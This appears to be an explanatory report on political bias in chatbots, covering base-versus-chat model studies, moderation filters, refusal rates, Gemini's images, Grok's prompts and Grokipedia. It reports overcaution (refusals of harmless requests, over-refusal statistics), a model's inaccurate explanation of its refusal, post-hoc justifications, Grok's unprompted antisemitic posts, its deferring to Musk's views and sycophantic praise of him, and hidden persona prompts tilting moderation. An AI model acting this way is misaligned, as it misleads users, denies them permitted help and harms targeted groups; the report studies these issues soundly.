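| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
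| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western families shifted against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven families, all but Yi, moved in the direction associated with their maker's country. The base models other than GLM all scored between −0.73 and −0.15, so Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates the bias.

Qwen supports that conclusion well. Its base model, trained mostly on Chinese text, gave a valid answer almost every time and was still close to neutral, while the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. When the researchers invented countries, the chat version rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, so its ratings didn't just reflect facts about real states.

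The evidence for the general claim about makers is weaker. The model families split six to one in the direction of their shifts, but if both directions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that also takes the size of the shifts into account gives stronger support (p = 0.032), but the result depends heavily on Qwen. GLM's supposed base model favoured some countries much more strongly than the other base models did, and post-training reduced those differences instead of increasing them. The researchers suspect that it had already been trained on chat-style examples. Without GLM, the split is five to one, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time.

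Some models rarely answered in the required format. Mistral's base model put 0.04 per cent of its probability on the two permitted letters, and its chat version put 9 per cent on them in English. The chat versions of GLM and Yi tended to begin with a line break or a bracket, so the researchers supplied that character before measuring the answer. Without this correction, Yi would have appeared to shift towards China. The chat version of Mistral, a French model, favoured France only in French (+0.45) and disfavoured it in English (−1.46).

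A user might not notice even Qwen's preference for China. When the researchers let the chat versions explain themselves before choosing, Qwen chose China and its opponents almost equally often. It tended to pick whichever country was option B and write a justification to match. The probabilities behind its choices still favoured China, but by +0.84, much less than the forced-choice figure of +2.91. The forced-choice figure is therefore a poor guide to what Qwen would write in conversation.

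### One model before and after

Tam examined American politics, using unfinished sentences instead of forced choices. The 84 prompts ranged from "Medicare for All would..." to "The best way to cook a steak is...". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B completed many of the political prompts as a partisan would, though not always for the same party. Its completions described abortion access as a right and Medicare for All as a disaster. Given the name of the conservative Heritage Foundation, it wrote in the foundation's voice. The chat version described the foundation from the outside and responded to contested issues with a list of perspectives, but its advice on cooking steak was similar to the base version's.

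Tam also examined the models' internal representations of text, which are long lists of numbers. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the chat version's numbers that separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones with high accuracy. Tam then scored each prompt along that direction, with positive scores for Republican and negative scores for Democratic.

The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 and the chat version's from −0.011 to 0.388, so post-training narrowed the range more than fourfold. The chat version's average, 0.169, was on the Republican side, but Tam attributes most of that lean to the tweets used to build the measuring tools and some of the rest to a formal, list-heavy style that was more common in Republican tweets.

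These figures measure how spread out the scores are, not which way they lean. Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as true partisan positions, because the direction came from the chat version. Tam's description of the chat version's answers as balanced is a personal judgement, and readers from both parties might see a slant in the order of the arguments.

Tam also concluded that the chat version had kept its partisan knowledge, because its internal numbers could still be used to separate the parties' tweets. Tam then looked for narrower patterns linked to political content, such as attacks on Biden or progressive advocacy. On these prompts, five appeared occasionally in the base model and never in the chat version. When Tam artificially added two of these patterns, the base model's text turned partisan (one made it call federal diversity programmes "a joke"), while the chat version's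 stayed balanced.

Tam concludes that post-training cut the link between the model's partisan knowledge and its writing, and the evidence is good for the patterns tested. But in Tam's earlier work, pushing the chat version along the whole partisan direction did change its stance, so some link must remain. In practice, a long conversation that reveals a user's politics might push the model in the same way, which Tam suggests but did not test.

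### Pretraining or post-training?

Ceron and colleagues conclude that models already match the politics of their data after pretraining. In OLMo 3, the only model family they could follow through every training stage, the base model's positions leaned the same way as the chat version's. Bladon and Bent instead trace bias to post-training, while Tam found that post-training made answers more balanced. Differences in topics and question formats explain part of this disagreement.

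Ceron's study and Bladon and Bent's differ most in their topics. A base model can lean left on welfare and still be neutral about a border clash between China and Indonesia if its training text contains more arguments for welfare than against it but doesn't consistently favor one side in border clashes. Bladon and Bent also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where the text might have favored one side. Their finding that base models were neutral is therefore weak evidence about domestic politics.

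Question format explains much of the gap between Tam's balanced answers and the left-wing scores that chatbots get on quizzes. A hypothetical example shows how the same training can produce both. Before post-training, a model supports a policy in 60 of 100 replies and opposes it in 40. Afterwards, it answers every open question with arguments for both sides, but when forced to choose, it picks support 95 times out of 100. Post-training would appear to have removed the lean in an open test but greatly increased it in a forced-choice test.

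The quiz format may also explain why some researchers found no lean in base models. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado reported that base models scored near the political centre on quizzes and showed a lean only after post-training. But base models often answer quizzes incoherently, and random answers average out near the centre. Ceron and colleagues repeated each statement often enough to detect a weak lean in very noisy answers. Even so, the OLMo 3 base model had no statistically significant position on two of the eight issues.

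All the models in the three studies had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so model size cannot explain the differences between the studies, but it limits how far their results apply to the much larger commercial chatbots. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Exler and colleagues in which larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. Differences by region do appear in larger models. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight recent models to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "enemy" or "aggressor". The Chinese models chose very similar languages, but GPT-5's choices were closer to theirs than to the other American models' choices. Without base models to compare, the researchers could not trace the cause.

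Tam found that Meta's chat version became more balanced, but in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment with standard preference pairs, neutral replies became less common on all three reported topics, whichever method they used. Post-training evidently has no fixed political effect, and Meta's data may have rewarded balance more than the public dataset in Bhatia's experiment did. Qwen's base model is harder to reconcile with the view that pretraining settles a model's politics, because it answered in the required format and was still neutral. Bladon and Bent accept, however, that other base models may have preferences their test did not detect.

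Pretraining can also affect post-training, because developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma scored answers according to different values, even when trained on the same preference data. A lean that appears only after post-training could therefore come from web text through the reward model, rather than from the raters.

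## Filters, refusals and hidden instructions when a chatbot answers

Post-training shapes how a chatbot tends to answer, but the company that runs it can still alter or block a reply while someone is using it. The fourth step of the critics' argument concerns these controls.

### One request, four stages

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a speech arguing that the country should halve immigration, and another asks for a speech arguing that it should double it. In a typical system, each request passes through four stages, and the two can part ways at any of them:

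1. An input classifier, a separate model, scores the message for hate, threats and other forbidden content. If the score is too high, the company can block the message or warn the user. Phrases that are more common in one side's requests may raise the score.
2. The software adds the system prompt. An instruction to avoid demeaning immigrants names no party, but it affects one speech far more than the other.
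3. The model writes the speech or refuses. It may also write both speeches and attach a warning to only one.
4. An output classifier scores the draft and can withhold it. A speech that links immigration to crime may resemble the hateful text that the classifier learned to catch.

Small differences in how often each stage blocks opposing views can add up. Suppose the input classifier, the model and the output classifier each stop 2 per cent of speeches arguing for more immigration and 5 per cent of those arguing for less. If they err independently, together they stop 5.9 per cent of the first group (1 − 0.98³) and 14.3 per cent of the second (1 − 0.95³).

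A tester can isolate one stage by switching off the others. For its test of protest flyers and limericks, the Oversight Board disabled the cloud providers' content filters and told the models, in the system prompt, to follow instructions exactly. The extra refusals to criticise restrictive governments therefore probably came from the models themselves.

The models' explanations did not reliably identify the cause of a refusal. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, it cited a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country", yet it wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump.

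The finished product can behave quite differently from the model inside it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the Muse Spark model with Meta AI, the assistant built on it. The model alone wrongly refused 11.0 per cent of harmless cybersecurity questions, while the assistant in its default mode refused 30.3 per cent. On OR-Bench, a broader test of harmless requests, the model wrongly refused 8.0 per cent and the assistant 5.1 per cent. These requests were not political, but the differences are a reason for caution about political tests run through a developer's interface, because users of the app may get different answers.

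A chatbot's refusals can also depend on who is asking. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, a 2024 study, found that ChatGPT was more likely to refuse to argue for a political position when the user seemed likely to disagree with it. Refusals varied even with the American football team the user supported, apparently because ChatGPT inferred the user's politics from the team. A paired-prompt test that gives the chatbot no information about the user would miss this effect.

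### The Gemini images

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to Gemini that generated images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks, users were sharing its images of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and complaining that it would not depict white people. Google suspended the feature on 22 February.

Google explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The company had wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, Raghavan wrote. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may want to see people of several ethnicities. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for.

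Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, identified two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range would be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

A general instruction could have produced the false historical images. If software adds "show people of different ethnicities" to every request, the addition suits "a doctor at work", but such diversity hardly existed among "German soldiers in 1943". Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) uses the images as an example of system prompts being a blunt tool. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could also mean further training, so it is unclear from Google's account which method was at fault.

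The images are poor evidence that Gemini's training data leaned left. Photographs and paintings of Vikings and of the Founding Fathers overwhelmingly show white people, and a model that reproduced that pattern would have drawn white people. Google's correction was strong enough to override what the image model had presumably learned.

The episode is better evidence for the critics' claim about company staff. Employees chose to promote variety, and their tests missed results that users found within weeks. Raghavan denied that Google meant Gemini to refuse to depict any group. But general overcaution does not explain why the complaints centred on white people. If requests for other groups went through, the model had learned or been instructed to treat the word "white" as a warning sign, and Raghavan did not say how that happened.

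### Insults and OpenAI's moderation filter

Critics had already found that a text filter treated groups unequally. In *Danger in the Machine*, a Manhattan Institute report, Rozado (2023) tested the system OpenAI used in January 2023 to detect hateful content. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults, and aimed each one at dozens of groups.

The filter was much more likely to flag an insult about women than the same insult about men. It also gave higher hate scores to insults about liberals than to insults about conservatives, and to insults about Democrats than to insults about Republicans. Disabled people, Black people and gay people ranked near the top, with Republicans and wealthy people at the bottom.

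Rozado concluded that the filter usually gave more protection to groups that the left regards as disadvantaged, but acknowledged exceptions. It gave little protection to people who were old, poor or less educated, and it protected Democrats more than Republicans, though few would call Democrats disadvantaged. The party gap was also the smallest of the three, with party labels explaining 2.4 per cent of the variation in scores in that comparison, against 6.6 per cent for ideological labels and 7.8 per cent for sex. Both parties ranked low, so the filter was fairly tolerant of insults to either.

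One defence is that a filter trained on real abuse will learn which groups receive the most of it. That could justify treating disabled and wealthy people somewhat differently, but hardly Democrats and Republicans.

OpenAI's training method may also have caused the uneven ranking. UnHerd (2022) quotes a company paper describing artificial training sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", in which the subject was either a demographic group or a random object. Rozado's test sentences closely resemble these. If OpenAI's examples included only some groups, the filter could have learned to react to those groups' names. This is conjecture, but it would explain how the ranking could be uneven without anyone having ranked the groups.

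Rozado's figures describe a filter from early 2023. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) examined a different error, testing how often several moderation services wrongly block acceptable writing, including stories, about identity groups. It notes that such systems have a history of wrongly flagging text by and about marginalised people.

The two errors can have the same source. A filter that reacts strongly to the word "gay" will catch more insults about gay people, which looks like favouritism in Rozado's test. It will also block more harmless stories about them, which looks like discrimination in the other test. A higher flag rate for a group can therefore harm that group as well as protect it.

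### Political personas as moderators

Companies increasingly use general-purpose language models to moderate content, and a written instruction can change such a model's political leaning. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), a University of Queensland study, measured how this affects moderation decisions. The researchers had six open models imitate invented people, using short descriptions drawn from a set of 200,000. Each model took the Political Compass test as each persona, and the researchers selected 400 personas per model from the extremes of the results.

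The three text models then judged, in character, whether 10,000 posts were hateful, and three models that also handle images did the same for 458 memes. Personas barely changed overall accuracy in most cases. Qwen2.5 32B was right 80.8 per cent of the time without a persona and 81.3 per cent with one. But the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small image model, fell from 63.8 to 57.3 per cent.

Stable accuracy concealed a change in the kind of mistake. The published rates for Llama 3.1 70B, converted into numbers of posts, show how:

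| Per 1,000 posts | Authoritarian-right personas | Libertarian-left personas |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged as hateful | 315 | 367 |
| Hateful posts missed | 57 | 36 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 154 | 185 |
| Total errors | 211 | 221 |

The left-wing personas caught 21 more hateful posts but wrongly flagged 31 more harmless ones. These differences largely cancel out, so a company checking only accuracy would see almost no difference.

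The effect was larger for abuse about politics. The researchers took 688 Reddit posts that human labellers had marked as abusive towards a political group, so every post a model failed to flag was an error. Llama 3.1 70B flagged these shares:

| Target of the abuse | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
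| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

Personas from each political side were better at spotting abuse of their own side. Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern, but in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing personas flagged more abuse of every group, including Republicans. Demartini, who led the team, suggests in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) that larger models absorb a political outlook more fully instead of smoothing it out. That conclusion is tentative because it rests on three text models from two families.

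*The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier experiment by members of the same team, found almost no link between a persona's politics and one image model's judgements of memes. The researchers then explicitly labelled the personas as left-wing or right-wing to strengthen the contrast. Subtle political cues may therefore matter less than explicit ones, at least for images.

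The experiment shows that an operator could tilt moderation towards one party with a few lines of hidden text. Standard accuracy checks could easily miss the change. The experiment did not test commercial filters, and no company is known to moderate with extreme personas.

### Llama 4 and the refusal rate

Some companies have responded to the critics by making their models refuse less. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published that April, stated that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the text available on the internet. It reported three improvements over Llama 3.3:

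- Refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7 per cent to below 2 per cent.
- Unequal refusals fell to less than 1 per cent on a set of debated questions.
- Answers with a "strong political lean" became half as common, a rate Meta described as comparable to that of Musk's Grok.

The announcement does not list the questions or define a strong lean, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

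Critics objected to both Meta's motive and its method. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Axios that the change was "a pretty blatant ideological play" to please the Trump administration. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI said that refusals are important to a usable model and questioned why Meta would advertise fewer. The LGBTQ+ organisation GLAAD said Llama 4 had referred to discredited "conversion therapy" in some answers, and objected to treating junk science as equal to established research. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* criticised Meta for focusing on political lean when far more research documents bias by race, gender and nationality.

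In May 2025 the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) still accused Meta AI of left-wing bias, citing its answers about the new pope. A handful of answers on one topic is not enough to show that the new answers were still slanted. Hanna's point, even if correct, concerns motive and does not show that they were worse. GLAAD's complaint is more specific, because it concerns false balance on a factual question.

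A model can refuse fewer requests without being less biased. For example, an older and a newer model might each receive 100 requests from the left and 100 matching requests from the right. If the older model refuses seven from each side, its refusal rate is 7 per cent, with no political difference. If the newer one refuses none from the left and four from the right, its rate is only 2 per cent, but all its refusals fall on one side. Meta's figure for unequal refusals addresses this problem, but it does not show when a model answers both requests and writes a much better essay for one party.

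A chatbot's political lean can become more visible when it answers more questions. The Oversight Board asked models whether to support the Japanese government and required a yes-or-no answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to choose, while Grok 4 Fast replied "No". Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models in Meta's announcement, almost never refused requests for an opinion like this one.

Refusal rates also depend on the requests. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from zero to 30 per cent across Anthropic's paired prompts and the Oversight Board's requests for political criticism. Meta's figure of less than 2 per cent may be accurate for Meta's questions, but it is not a general measure of how often the model refuses requests.

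### The cost of each error

A filter can block lawful speech or let abuse through, and moving its threshold usually reduces one error by increasing the other. In the Queensland figures for Llama 3.1 70B, the left-wing personas missed 21 fewer hateful posts but wrongly flagged 31 more harmless ones. That is an improvement only if missing a hateful post does at least one and a half times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. Accuracy scores don't measure the relative harm of the two errors, and people who disagree about it will prefer different filters even if they agree about which posts are hateful.

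When a chatbot wrongly blocks a request, the user loses an essay, a joke or a piece of information. Penn Engineering describes how ChatGPT declined to write a script from the summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode and displayed a warning about its usage policies. A novelist can work around one such refusal, but the harm grows when many products rely on the same model. A restriction trained into the model can affect all of them, and the businesses that build on it may be unable to remove it.

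Abuse that gets past moderation harms the people it targets. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers research into Meta's social networks after the company relaxed its rules. Meta disputes the finding and says that, by its own data, hate speech remained stable throughout 2025. Even if the research is right, it concerns abuse that a platform publishes to an audience. A chatbot's reply initially reaches one person, so the immediate harm may be smaller, but a user can ask for a hundred insulting messages and post them all.

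Abuse that filters miss leaves evidence that its targets can show to others, but usually only the person who asked sees a wrongful refusal. The Oversight Board recommends that companies tell users when a law, a government request or a company policy has affected a reply, and identify the restriction. Such notices would let outsiders count the refusals each policy causes and check whether they affect one side more.

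## "Truth-seeking" as a design goal

Elon Musk's remedy for "woke AI" is a model that follows the evidence even when its answers offend people. His company xAI launched Grok with that aim in November 2023. Soon afterwards, David Rozado gave Grok the Political Compass test, and its answers placed it on the libertarian left, slightly further from the centre than ChatGPT. Musk promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", which is a different goal from following the evidence.

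By 2025 Musk was blaming the training text. In a post on 20 June, he complained of "far too much garbage" in any model trained on "uncorrected data" (quoted in Ngo 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* describes his plan, under which Grok would rewrite that corpus, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would retrain the model on the result. Musk also asked X users to send in "divisive facts", meaning statements "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

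The plan is partly circular, because Grok learned from the text it would correct. It could still catch some errors, such as contradictory dates or a citation that does not support its claim, but it would have trouble with a mistake that nearly every source repeats. If it deleted a true statement as an error, the retrained model would have less text from which to learn the truth.

A collection of divisive facts can mislead even if each one is accurate. A list of crimes committed by immigrants, for example, could give readers the wrong idea of how much crime immigrants commit if it left out crimes committed by everyone else. A developer who wants a truthful model therefore needs a rule for choosing facts as well as a way of checking them.

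### Instructions to distrust the media

xAI also tried to steer Grok through its system prompt. In May 2025 the prompt for Grok's account on X told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. It also named "truth-seeking and neutrality" as Grok's core beliefs. By July, Fortune (2025) reported, the prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate.

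Telling a model to distrust newspapers makes it more accurate only if its other sources are better. If it relies more on X posts, and those are wrong more often, its answers will get worse.

The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion, moved to the left. Short instructions could evidently change a model's politics within days, though not always in the direction its owner wanted. The prompts contained no new evidence about taxes or abortion, so the test gives no reason to think the later answers were truer.

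The Decoder noted in July 2025 that xAI had published Grok's prompts but had disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much rewritten text went into later versions.

### The Grok episodes of May and July 2025

For several hours in May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the target of organised extermination. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt. The company did not name the person, but it added checks on prompt changes and began publishing Grok's prompts. In February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, an xAI co-founder had similarly blamed an employee acting alone.

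The July episode unfolded over about a week:

1. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By 6 July the prompt included the instruction about politically incorrect claims.
2. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the software that runs Grok's account on X.
3. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that in some cases no user had prompted it to do so. Grok stopped replying that evening.
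4. On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".
5. On 12 July, xAI apologised and blamed the update.

According to the apology, which The Post Millennial quotes, the update ran for 16 hours and reactivated old code that made Grok susceptible to existing X posts, including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The old code also restored earlier instructions, including one not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". This wording did not appear in the published history of Grok's prompts, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, so publishing the prompts had not shown outsiders everything that xAI told the model.

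The timing supports xAI's account, since 16 hours from 11 p.m. covers most of 8 July. But the newer instruction about politically incorrect claims was in force at the same time, and xAI removed it after the posts appeared. Czopek (2025) concludes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that both Grok's instructions and the material it draws on probably contributed. Musk's explanation covers the replies that users baited Grok into writing, but not the unprompted ones.

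Levin's conjecture about ChatGPT may apply here in reverse. If slurs often appear near the phrase "politically incorrect" in web text, a model told to be politically incorrect may produce slurs as well as blunt opinions. The episode would then count against a badly chosen instruction rather than against following the evidence, since the evidence doesn't support praising Hitler.

xAI then revised the prompt. The new version told Grok to search for sources representing "all parties" on controversial questions, and it permitted politically incorrect claims only with empirical support, not anecdotes. The company had put a rule about balance next to its rule about truth.

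When users asked Grok 4, released on 9 July, for its opinion on a contentious subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's views before replying. It did not do this for a question about the best type of mango, The Decoder reported, and its published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

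### Later versions of Grok

These faults belong to particular versions and prompts. xAI has released many versions since, but some problems recurred in a new form. In November 2025, around the release of Grok 4.1, users found that the chatbot praised Musk absurdly, rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting".

Later tests on ordinary political questions do not show Grok to be far to the right of its rivals. Grok 4 came close to the top of Anthropic's even-handedness test in late 2025, and in the Washington Post's test of June 2026, Grok 4.3 answered with only left-leaning arguments about as often as Claude did. But studies of Grok's lean disagree. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites one that places Grok among the left-leaning majority and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. None of these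 results are for Grok 4.7, which came out in September 2026.

### Grokipedia

The most visible result of Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokepedia". Musk said on a podcast that Grok had gone through the million most popular Wikipedia articles, researched each subject elsewhere online, corrected mistakes and added context. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports that the articles therefore carry the label "fact-checked by Grok".

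Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles about himself. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), he counts 32 errors in one 5,600-word Grokipedia article, or about one per 175 words. Another Grokipedia article merges him with a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's 700-word entry had no errors, but it included no criticism of his work and dwelt on trivial events. Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details and adding context that Wikipedia often lacks. One person's biography is a tiny sample, but its subject is unusually well placed to spot mistakes.

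Grok also does much of the checking. Readers can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to accept them. By February 2026 it was also submitting most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) found that decisions on edits stopped around 24 April. Three months later, 13,002 suggestions were still waiting, and the article on SpaceX did not mention that the company had gone public in June. A mass rewrite in March had also made the log relabel many accepted edits as rejected, even where the changes seemed to have survived. A truth-seeking encyclopedia has to correct its errors, but readers had no working way to get them corrected for five months, until editing resumed in late September.

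Vlahos and colleagues tested Grokipedia's political neutrality after the March rewrite. They gave four AI models, including Grok 4, the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on 1,394 members of government around the world. Each model rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The models rated 39 per cent of the Grokipedia articles as biased either way, against 29.7 per cent of the Wikipedia articles. All four models found more bias in Grokipedia, though Grok found the smallest difference.

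The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' scores for each politician's party. In Grokipedia, a politician whose party was one standard deviation further right on economics received a rating 0.22 points more favourable, other positions being equal. Wikipedia favoured politicians whose parties supported gay rights, but by only 0.08 points per standard deviation. Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some support, but his replacement has a larger bias. The researchers did not check the models' ratings against human judgements, and the four models gave a politician's articles exactly the same rating less than a quarter of the time, though they seldom disagreed about the direction.

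*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of American politicians in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two. In February 2026, 89 per cent of Republicans' biographies were further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, as were 53 per cent of Democrats'. The averages were almost the same in November.

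For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers also had a score based on voting records, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. They fitted this formula:

change in lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The formula gives a Republican at +0.5 a shift of 0.18 to the right and a Democrat at −0.5 a shift of 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. Their formula supports the stretching, but its constant of 0.067 also adds a rightward shift for everyone, so a Republican shifts further than an equally partisan Democrat. Koch and Posztos found no extra shift for Republicans whose campaigns Musk's political action committee had supported.

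For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia begins the same report with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which led the classifier to rate the author as almost certain to support conservatives. But the phrase accurately describes DeWine, and a liberal could have written it. The finding's main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the classifier cannot distinguish describing a position from endorsing it. The example also shows that accuracy does not guarantee neutrality, since two accurate articles can put different facts first.

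### Three questions for a truth-seeking model

Truth and balance sometimes require the same answer from a chatbot and sometimes different ones. Which it is depends on the kind of question.

A truth-seeking model should state settled facts plainly, even when they have become partisan. One question in SciQ, a collection of science questions, is what is primarily to blame for recent global warming, and the listed answer is "human actions". *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) identifies it as one of the few items in its data with a potential political leaning. A model required to represent both parties equally might present natural cycles as an equally good explanation, which would be false balance. The same rule has to apply to facts that are awkward for the left. Nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of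 electricity than coal, and a truthful model should tell an anti-nuclear campaigner so. Balance is useful when the user asks what to do about warming, because people who accept the same science disagree about carbon taxes and nuclear reactors.

A model should answer differently when the facts are uncertain. The New York Times asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. An earlier version replied that it could not say without more data. The Decoder reports that after the July 2025 prompt change, Grok answered the same question by saying that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

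The result of such a comparison depends on whether one counts deaths, attacks or damaged property, and on how one classifies attackers with confused motives. A truthful answer would give the main counts and their weaknesses, much like a balanced answer, which would explain which counts each side relies on and why. The two would differ if the best data on killings, for example, clearly showed that one side was responsible for more. The model would then have to report that result to be truthful, and refusing to choose could be as misleading as overconfidence.

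The third question, about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, is largely about values. Grok at first answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and promised to fix the answer by morning, and it changed to "low fertility rates", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Evidence can show how far birth rates have fallen and how many people believe false reports, but ranking the two dangers requires a judgement about what in Western civilisation most needs protecting. Neither answer was more truthful, and the new one matched Musk's known opinions.

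Balance lets a model describe several rankings and explain what each one assumes, while truth only requires that the supporting facts be right. If the model has to pick one ranking, it must base the choice on something else. For example, Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts, and xAI's explanation was that the model had no opinion of its own and looked for its maker's.

People have no agreed way to check a moral answer as they can check a birth rate, so the developer of a truth-seeking model would have to decide which moral answers to reward in training. This would be so even if moral questions have true answers that a model could in principle look for, as some philosophers argue.

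### Does training for truth produce a left-wing lean?

A developer might hope to keep politics out of a model by training it only on uncontroversial facts. Fulay and colleagues tested something close to this in 2024 with reward models, which score answers during post-training. They began with three existing reward models trained on human preferences, all of which gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones.

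The researchers then trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, and trained on four datasets, which were SciQ, FEVER (claims about people and things, based on Wikipedia), TruthfulQA (questions that can lead models to repeat falsehoods) and a set of simple facts and falsehoods written by AI models. They removed the political content they found, which made up about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other datasets.

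To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of opposing statements on matching topics. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that clean energy subsidies waste taxpayers' money. The reward models gave left-leaning statements a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Larger models usually leaned further left.

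The lean varied by topic. Adding the study's overall effect to its adjustment for each topic gives the following gaps, in the arbitrary units of the reward scores:

| Topic | Reward for right-leaning minus left-leaning statements |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The results by topic don't fit well with the explanation that models which learn to recognise truth prefer left-wing statements because the facts favour the left. If that were the reason, we would expect a large gap on climate change, where science settles a central question, and small gaps where people mainly disagree about values. But the gap on labour unions was more than three times as large as the gap on climate change. On the death penalty, which is also largely a dispute about values, the models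 preferred the conservative side.

Another possible explanation is that the models were responding to style. If false statements in the training data contained more negative words, and right-leaning statements did too, a model could penalise both for their wording. The researchers tested this with a simple statistical model that used only single words and short phrases. It reproduced the left-wing lean on the AI-written facts, but its results showed no clear relationship to the larger models' results on the other three sets. Wording may therefore explain part of the result, but the simple model would miss subtler features of style, such as a measured tone.

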